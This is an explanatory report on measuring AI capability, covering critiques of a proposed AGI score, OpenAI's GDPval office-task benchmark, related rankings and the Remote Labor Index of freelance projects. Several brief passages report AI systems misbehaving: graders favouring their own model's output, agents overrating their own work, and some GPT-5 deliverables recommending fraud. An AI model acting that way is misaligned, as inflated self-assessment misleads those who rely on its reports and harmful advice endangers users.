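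Deciding which abilities are essential to general intelligence is difficult. Suppose a blind person gets zero for visual processing and full marks in the other nine domains. (In practice, some of the other tests also require sight.) The arithmetic mean would be 90%, but the coherence-based score would be about 38%, even though nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. The same problem arises within domains. GPT-5 got 60% for auditory processing because it transcribed speech well and had a fairly natural voice. Fourati's stricter calculation reduces this almost to zero because GPT-5 scored nothing for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, although speech recognition is still useful without a good sense of rhythm.

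Fourati is right that the total hides GPT-5's worst weakness, but the new formula treats every weakness as equally disabling. The table of ten scores is more informative than either average. Hendrycks and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Fourati separately, but they concede much the same point in *A Definition of AGI*. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

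### Unequal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting treats very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

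Reynolds would instead weight each domain by its centrality, meaning how much the rest of intelligence depends on it. Between 60% and 90% of the weighting is based on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and the rest on a judgement about which abilities the others need to work. In Reynolds' illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and working memory gets 12%, as does the reading and writing domain. Vision and hearing get 8% each, the two long-term memory domains get 7% each, and speed gets 6%.

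These weights make the original problem worse. Reynolds' main example of a failure that equal weights understate was a lack of memory storage, and these weights reduce that domain from 10% of the total to 7%. Applied to the published domain scores, they raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. A system that could not retain anything but had perfect scores in every other domain would get 93%.

The cause is probably that the weights rely on human correlations. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories to some extent, so the results can't show what happens to reasoning or planning when that ability is missing. Reynolds recognises that correlations are a poor substitute for experiments in which researchers weaken one ability and see which others suffer. Such experiments would be unethical in people but may be possible with AI, and Reynolds would use their results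 to revise the weights. Until then, he wants developers to report the equally weighted score as well.

The score depends as much on the boundaries between domains as on their weights. Reynolds notes that CHC theory has a single broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score to 61% without changing its abilities.

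### Testing whether abilities last

Reynolds also proposes testing a system repeatedly. This proposal draws on the homeostatic property cluster, a concept from the philosophy of biology for a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many features because of common ancestry and reproduction. On this account, general intelligence consists of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together when conditions change. A person whose working memory suffers under stress, for instance, may concentrate harder on what matters or rely more on existing knowledge. A single test session measures the abilities but reveals little about these mechanisms.

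Reynolds would measure stability in three ways. Profile stability uses the correlation between a system's ten scores before and after a change, such as a delay, rewording of the questions or the removal of a tool. This detects changes in the pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The correlation stays perfect if every score falls by half, so Reynolds adds a separate measure of the overall drop.

The durable learning test checks whether the system retains what it learns. The assessor teaches it something new, tests it immediately, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If it scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has retained 75%, 50% and 25% of its initial performance, for an average of 0.5. This test seems the most useful of the three because it would measure GPT-5's worst domain on a continuous scale, whereas the original score for memory storage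 was zero.

In the error decay test, the system gets five attempts at a difficult task, with feedback between them. It earns credit for a net reduction in errors and loses credit for attempts that make things worse.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three results, so a system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55, whereas an arithmetic mean would give 0.67.

Reynolds' example figures are illustrative, and the empirical work was still to come in 2025. Reynolds does make a testable prediction that when two systems have similar totals but clearly different stability, the more stable one should do better in real use within six months. Reynolds accepts that the framework adds nothing if the two perform identically.

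### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

An AI system can appear to have a good memory because its software keeps supplying old material. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to put a huge amount of text, such as all the code for a project, into the model's working memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Another workaround is to let the model search a database when its own recall is unreliable. They argue that this retrieves facts but doesn't give the system a memory of its own experience.

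People use notebooks and search engines too, so tool use alone can't disqualify a system. Reynolds distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that replace one, and proposes testing a system with its usual tools, with impaired tools and with none. In one invented example, a system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 45% with impaired tools and 20% with none, which suggests that most of its score depended on the tools. Another system's score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%, so it evidently has the ability without the tools, and they improve it.

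This test is useful for finding out where an ability comes from, but Reynolds would go further and score systems with impaired or minimal tools. That seems too strict for judging what a system can do in practice. If an AI keeps reliable notes for a year and uses them well, its user has little reason to care whether the memories are in the model or in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case when the workaround fails at the actual task, such as when the AI loses track of a project after three weeks.

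Some people think current models are already intelligent enough for AGI and lack only the right harness, or scaffolding. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replies that some of the gaps seem to be in raw skills, and that even if only scaffolding were missing, we would not have AGI until someone had built it.

### Whether human categories fit AI

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If every healthy adult had some ability to the same degree, it would not affect the correlations between test scores, and CHC theory might have no category for it. An AI could lack that ability and still get full marks.

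The blog post *a bad definition of agi* gives a possible example. Its author asked an AI model to make a change. The model made it, and said it wasn't a good idea only when the author asked. The author compares this to a hairdresser who follows a customer's instructions perfectly and then says the haircut looks awful. Most people would have mentioned the problem first. The author thinks GPT-5 lacks something that most humans have, but admits it is hard to specify. One anecdote can't establish that an ability is missing, though none of the ten domains directly tests whether a system volunteers a warning.

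Some evidence suggests that AI abilities also correlate with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies finding that many of them correlate strongly with the computing power used in a model's initial training. But this could just mean that larger models are better at most things. It doesn't show that AI abilities divide into the same ten groups as human ones, and GPT-5's combination of a perfect score in mathematics and a zero in memory storage would be extraordinary in a person.

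The ten domains can still serve as a checklist, like DeepMind's faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues also added items that matter especially for AI, such as avoiding hallucinations and remembering a user's preferences.

### Full marks and economic usefulness

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. An AGI by their definition could lack the specialist knowledge that many jobs require.

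A system with an AGI score of 100% might also cost too much to use. Reynolds points out that a generally intelligent system could be too slow or expensive to be worth using, while a narrow system for drug discovery could be extremely valuable. Todd considers a more demanding definition, under which AI counts as AGI only if employers would prefer to hire it over a human for almost any job. A system that scores 100% could fail to meet that definition just because of its price.

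## GDPval, which compares AI with professionals on office tasks

GDPval is a test in which AI systems and experienced professionals do the same office tasks, and other professionals judge whose work is better without being told which is which. OpenAI released it in September 2025. Its main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, 47.6%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83.0% for its own GPT-5.4.

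GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and GDPval tries to measure fairly directly how well AI does such work. Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher and first author of the GDPval paper, called it "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

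### How OpenAI chose the tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, drew occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, finance and health care. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o label them as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with important or frequent tasks counting for more.

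GDPval covers 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. GDPval tests only the desk work in these jobs, so a nurse's task might be to write a care plan but never to treat a patient.

Professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own experience. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of those who applied. Other experts then reviewed each task about five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though some take half an hour and others take weeks.

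The paper's results come from the 220 public tasks, five for each occupation. Five tasks are far too few to judge how well AI does a particular job, so the overall rate is much more reliable than the rate for lawyers or nurses alone.

### One task from prompt to verdict

The *GDPval* conference poster shows a task for concierges. The AI plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. It must write a procedure for handling these members' reservations, as a PDF that colleagues can use on screen or in print. The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots.

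The professional who wrote the task also produces a PDF, which is the human baseline. The AI gets the same request and files and has to finish the job without asking questions. In the original tests, each model attempted each task three times.

Three graders from the same occupation then compared each attempt with the professional's version. They saw the request, the reference files and the two unlabelled PDFs, and rated the AI's version as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders had to explain their choice in writing.

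Three attempts and three graders give nine verdicts per task. Suppose the AI wins three of them, ties one and loses five. Its win-or-tie rate on the task is (3 + 1) ÷ 9, or 44%. The overall rate is the average of these rates over all 220 tasks.

The grading was not perfectly blind, because a model's style could give it away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The graders also disagreed a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%, compared with 50% for two people picking winners by coin toss. Averaging many verdicts removes much of this noise from the overall rate, but a verdict on any one PDF is not very reliable.

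### Win-or-tie rates from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

Claude Opus 4.1's figure in the first results is 47.6% in every account, but the original version of *GDPval* described it as "just over half" of the tasks. The revised version corrects this to "just under half".

OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), says in one place that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and in another that it more than tripled. The GDPval paper supports the larger claim. It reports win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's rate is 3.1 times GPT-4o's. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives a slightly higher figure of 13.7% for GPT-4o, probably because it includes ties, while the paper's table counts only outright wins.

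Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not listed | Not listed | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not listed | Not listed | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Not listed | Not listed | 82.0% |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives the split for the two GPT-5.2 models. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score when the review came out in February. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March (The Next Web, 2026).

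OpenAI has documented its newer figures less fully than the first ones. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, but doesn't describe the graders. Brand and Burnham list expert judgement as GDPval's method, but note that OpenAI hasn't said how many judges it used after the original paper. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2. This probably accounts for little of the 12-point gap between them, since raising GPT-5's reasoning effort across its whole range had added at most about six points.

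Some of the progress may come from training on similar work. When OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, its performance improved. If the training made the model better at spreadsheets and reports in general, the higher score reflects a real improvement. But abilities that GDPval doesn't test may not have improved at the same rate.

### What a 50% rate means

The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the AI's favour, so an AI exactly as good as the professional would score above 50%.

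Let t be the share of comparisons that end in a tie. If the AI and the professional are equally good, each wins half of the rest, so the AI's win-or-tie rate is:

(1 − t) ÷ 2 + t = (1 + t) ÷ 2

GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons with professionals, tied 21% and lost 29%, so it won or tied about 71%. With the same share of ties, a model whose work was equal in quality to the professionals' would have won or tied 60.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it was behind the professionals however the rest divided into wins and ties.

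Counting ties with wins can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.2 Pro is only three points ahead of GPT-5.2 on wins and ties together, but ten points ahead on wins alone. Brand and Burnham still prefer the combined figure, because on some tasks the professional's work leaves so little room for improvement that a tie is the best possible result. The combined figure seems right for deciding whether AI can meet a professional standard, but wins alone are more useful for measuring how far AI exceeds it.

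The AI's work can be usable even when it loses a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate GPT-5's work in comparisons it had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3% of all ratings, were for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

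GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons outright, and the other 61% were losses or ties. By these ratings, up to about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and up to about 2% were dangerous. An employer might accept that rate of unfit work if someone checks it, but that rate of dangerous work is alarming for a pharmacist or a nurse. The win-or-tie rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts a dangerous error and a usable but weaker report equally as losses. The paper has no equivalent ratings of the professionals' losing work, so it can't show whether people make such errors less often.

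A high rate also doesn't mean that AI can do the same share of a job, because the 44 occupations involve physical work, meetings and confidential records that GDPval leaves out. GDPval doesn't measure how much of all paid work AI can do, which researchers usually study with lists of occupational tasks.

### File formats and presentation

AI did far worse in 2025 when it had to deliver plain text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these rates from a chart in the paper:

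| Format | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The Decoder suggests that attractive layout sways the graders, and that plain text removes this advantage.

Some evidence suggests that presentation affects win rates. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt telling it to convert its files to images and check them for errors before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But appearance is often part of the job. Another GDPval task asks for a stage plot for a touring band, a one-page diagram showing where each microphone and speaker goes. The venue's crew needs to be able to read the plot, so getting every item right is not enough.

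Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that the occupations and tasks requiring plain text tend to differ from those requiring slides or spreadsheets. Claude's 14% could therefore mean that it wrote badly or that the plain-text tasks were harder for it. Having models deliver the same content in several formats would help show which explanation is right.

### Speed and cost after review and rework

OpenAI claimed in its launch post that leading models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. It added that these figures covered only the model's running time and price, not the human work of checking and correcting its output.

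Checking removes almost all of the gain. A professional needs 404 minutes for a public task on average, while a grader needs 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, so it took about 4.5 minutes. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the expected time is:

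4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the professional instead keeps trying until GPT-5 succeeds, the expected time is (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster. The cost figures follow the same pattern:

| Model | Measure | AI alone | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Speed | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
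| GPT-5 | Speed | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5 | Cost | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o would have made the professional slower, because it failed so often that most of the reviewing time went to waste.

These figures are calculated rather than observed from people at work. The formula for repeated tries assumes the AI has the same chance of success each time. In practice, the AI may fail the same task repeatedly, which would make retrying less worthwhile. But a professional can improve the prompt after a failure and will probably review later attempts faster. The calculation also ignores the time firms spend reviewing human work, which makes AI look worse than it should, and the cost of disastrous mistakes, which makes it look better.

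Better models save more time, but the time spent on review limits the gain. With the same times and GPT-5.4's success rate of 83%, which counts ties as successes, trying the model once would make the professional about 2.2 times faster. Even a model that always succeeded would make the professional only 3.6 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. To get close to the claimed 100-fold speedup, people would have to stop checking most of the work.

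### GDPval-AA, a ranking without a human baseline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. It uses the same 220 public tasks but compares models with one another rather than with professionals, so its ratings measure something different from OpenAI's win-or-tie rates.

Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness, which lets it browse the web and run commands on a computer. AI judges then compare two models' work without being told which model produced which. In February 2026, the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges for the current version, 2.1. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It fixes DeepSeek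 V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it.

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* on 26 November 2026, with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. The comparison includes no professional's work, so the ratings don't measure whether any model is better than a professional.

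A model that learns new games much faster than its predecessor doesn't necessarily produce better office work. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the games in ARC-AGI-3, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra may have stopped working too early. It used 24 turns per task, where a turn is one message and the actions that go with it, while Sol used 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60. A user who asked Astra to check its work might get a better result.

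AI judges are much cheaper than experts, but they add errors of their own. OpenAI built an experimental AI grader for GDPval, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. It was less accurate on the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this lower accuracy to evidence that models often favour their own output, as the grader was a version of GPT-5. A panel of models from different companies should reduce this bias, but it can't remove biases that all the models share, such as favouring long reports.

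### Epoch AI's objections

Brand and Burnham expect GDPval scores to rise as AI becomes more useful, but they argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs. Their main reason is that the prompts are too complete. Office workers often have to find out what their manager wants, which files matter and whether the task is worth doing, but GDPval's task writers have already done this and supplied only the relevant material.

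Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, which is some defence of the prompts. But Patwardhan and colleagues' own experiment supports the objection. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

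The AI also delivers its work once and gets no feedback. A lawyer would normally talk to the client before drafting a brief and revise it afterwards. This restriction could hurt the AI as well as help it, since a client's comments might let it fix an error that made it lose the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges that the complete prompts and the single attempt are both limitations, and it plans more interactive tasks.

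Some of the tasks are going out of date. Over half rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham found two with links that no longer worked. About 5% treat a past date as if it were in the present or future. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. This makes later scores slightly less comparable with earlier ones, but 5% of the tasks is too few to explain the rise in the best win-or-tie rate from 47.6% to 83.0%.

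Brand and Burnham also don't know how OpenAI encouraged graders to think like paying customers rather than judge on superficial features. This concern is harder to dismiss than the one about old tasks, because it affects every comparison.

If GDPval became saturated, Brand and Burnham would expect office work to change as programming already has, with people spending less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. That would be a huge change, but it would not mean that employers could hire AI in place of a person.

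### Tests with messier workplaces

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI in a more realistic office setting. It has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, which take experts about two hours each. The AI works in folders and applications that contain duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and ignore the non-European privacy laws and an unrelated client's documents in the same folders.

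An AI judge checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%. At the time, GPT-5.2 Pro had 74% on GDPval. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 in March included a testimonial that the new model had taken first place, but it didn't give a score.

The two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that a messy office cuts AI's performance by more than half. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, which may also contain mistakes, while APEX-Agents requires particular facts and has no human score for comparison. The task writers also used AI to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be harder than ordinary work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness also lowers models' scores by giving them 79 tools to manage, many of which do things a model could do more easily by writing code.

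AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, adds longer projects. Its 91 tasks belong to four business problems that each unfold over several weeks, with thousands of files such as emails, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. Later tasks depend on earlier ones, but the AI starts each one afresh from a standard set of earlier results, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tasks. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the AI never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions, one of the main difficulties of a long project. The AI still can't ask anyone a question. Like GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase rates models against one another, with GPT-5.5 fixed at 1000.

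## The Remote Labor Index, which tests complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a set of architectural drawings, to a standard a paying client would accept. The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that warns about AI risks, released it in October 2025. The best system at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best rate was 41.3%.

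Professionals took 28.9 hours on average to complete an RLI project, about four times as long as an office task in GDPval. The median was 11.5 hours, because a few very long projects raised the average. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, which gives a clear view of what AI can do without help.

### From past jobs to test projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them about $41 for each project they had already completed. The freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on the site. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere online, the researchers had 240, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Together, these projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

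Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product, which serves as the human baseline. The team has published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private to prevent contamination.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversations with the client. They also left out work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that evaluators can't open in a web browser. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding it makes sense in a test designed to track progress, but it lowered the first scores.

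### Judging a ring design

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The AI gets a photograph of the original ring and a table of its specifications. It must produce a 3D model of the new ring and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's. Each gives the AI's work one of three ratings:

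1. It is worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

The evaluators decide by majority vote. If the professional's ring has a small flaw, they excuse a similar flaw in the AI's. They can stop as soon as they find a fault that makes the work unusable, and in 2025 they took 11.4 minutes on average.

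The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) compares several models' rings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models did, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, so the ring was not acceptable as finished work. A checklist could easily miss such a fault. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists and found that a design could satisfy them and still look amateurish.

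### Automation rate, Elo and dollars

The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work scores a 2 or a 3. A near miss receives no credit, so Fable 5's ring was counted the same as an empty file would have been.

The RLI's Elo ratings do give credit for near misses. Evaluators compare two AI systems' attempts at the same project and decide which is closer to being acceptable, or which is better if both are acceptable. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point gap means the higher-rated side is favored by ten to one. In October 2025, the leading system, the AI agent Manus, was rated 509. ChatGPT agent was rated higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 454 to 441, even though it had completed three projects and Sonnet five.

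Another measure, dollars earned, adds up what the professionals charged for the projects that the AI completed. Manus completed six projects worth $1,720, or 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value.

"Autoflation" measures how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients use AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost:

Autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

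Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can complete only the $200 project, for $50. The total falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%.

This formula ignores the money spent on failed attempts, which a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed also has to pay. The omission matters more now that each attempt costs more. The average attempt cost $2.34 in 2025, and in July 2026 the team allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Spending the full $150 on all 240 projects would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each success, compared with an average human price of $633. Fable 5 finished most projects without reaching the limit, so the true figure was lower.

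### Results up to November 2026

The number of completed projects in this table follows from the published percentages:

| Model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
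| Gemini 4 Argon | By November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports in July gave Fable 5 a success rate of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and the rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the missing projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard both now give 15.8%. That matches 38 successes out of 240, so evaluators may have judged the remaining projects later.

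The November figures come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that cites the 10 November leaderboard. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for automation rates. If we treat the projects as a random sample, the margin of error is about five percentage points for a model near 20% and six for Fable 5.2. Chance could therefore explain the order of the models between 17.1% and 21.3%, but not Fable 5.2's lead.

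The Center for AI Safety claims that the best rate doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, as Welingelichte Kringen reports. The claim about doubling fits the data, since going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes about four doublings, and this happened in just over a year. However, it depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without that model, the best rate would be 21.3% and the doubling time about four months. The rate can also double only once more, because it can't exceed 100%. The claim about remote work is a forecast that covers all such work, much of which the RLI doesn't test.

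### Better models or better software

The first results may have understated what AI could do. Brand and Burnham point out that models had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so models working on the Linux desktop had to use weaker alternatives. In another setup, models relied on a separate AI video generator, which often garbled written text. The harness made some difference, since GPT-5 completed four projects with one harness and two with another.

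By July 2026 the team was running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, two programs that software developers use every day. The team also let the models click and type in graphical programs and gave them more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. It raised the time limit to 24 hours.

The team also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. One AI does the project, and a second opens the files, checks them against the brief and criticizes them as a demanding client would. The first then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. According to the Center for AI Safety, this helps because AI systems tend to overrate their own work. The loop may also be why a larger budget has become useful. In 2025, models stopped after spending $2.34 on average, although they could have spent up to $30.

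The Center for AI Safety doesn't say how much each change added, and it hasn't published scores for the 2025 models in the new setup, so the rise from Opus 4.6's 4.2% to Opus 4.8's 8.3% could come from the model, the software or both. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software and completed only nine projects, so those two changes were evidently not enough for a model of that generation to complete many.

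Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is more informative, because both ran in Claude Code with the same tools, time limit and critic. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects, and most of that difference is probably due to the model. Its budget was $150 rather than $50, but mainly because it costs more for the same amount of text. Even if better software accounted for the whole rise from 2.5% to 8.3%, that would be less than a sixth of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. The November models also had up to 24 hours and a fixed budget, so better models are very likely the main reason for the later gains.

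### Why an automated judge failed

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the team tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team calibrated the judge on work from four older models, adjusting its acceptance threshold until it accepted about 3%, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had accepted.

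The judge then assessed two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge's rate was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and more than twice too high for Opus 4.8. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar errors. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). It could therefore help show which of two models is better, but it can't show how much of the work AI can do.

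The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because it lacks the same computer skills as the AI systems it assesses. In an interior design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The calibration probably contributed too, because matching the overall rate on crude work from older models doesn't ensure that a judge accepts the right projects, and newer models make work that looks convincing at first glance.

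Human evaluators could also become less reliable as AI's work improves. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence of reliability when almost all of the AI's work fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. It re-examined every project that evaluators had accepted, along with 50 random comparisons, and found no wrongful rejections among the 50. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

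### Human time did not predict success

AI models did about as well or slightly better on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found this in July 2026, when it grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and calculated each model's success rate in each group.

Time horizons describe an AI system by the length of task it can complete, which assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. That assumption works fairly well within a field like programming, but on the RLI the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Current models fail at transcribing a piece of music or testing a video game, which a professional can do fairly quickly. They can complete some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

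The finding is evidence against a single time horizon for all remote work, but it doesn't prove that project length makes no difference. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes across the groups, too few to detect a small effect of length. Freelancers reported their own hours, often as round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. Errors like these tend to hide a real relationship. The reported times are still informative, because they correlate strongly with what the freelancers charged. The Center for AI Safety accepts that the pattern may change as models improve.

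### How the choice of projects affects the rate

The sample leans heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture and audio. Brand and Burnham say this is mainly because evaluators had to be able to judge the result by looking at or listening to it. AI is generally weaker at this kind of work than at text, so the choice of projects probably lowers the automation rate.

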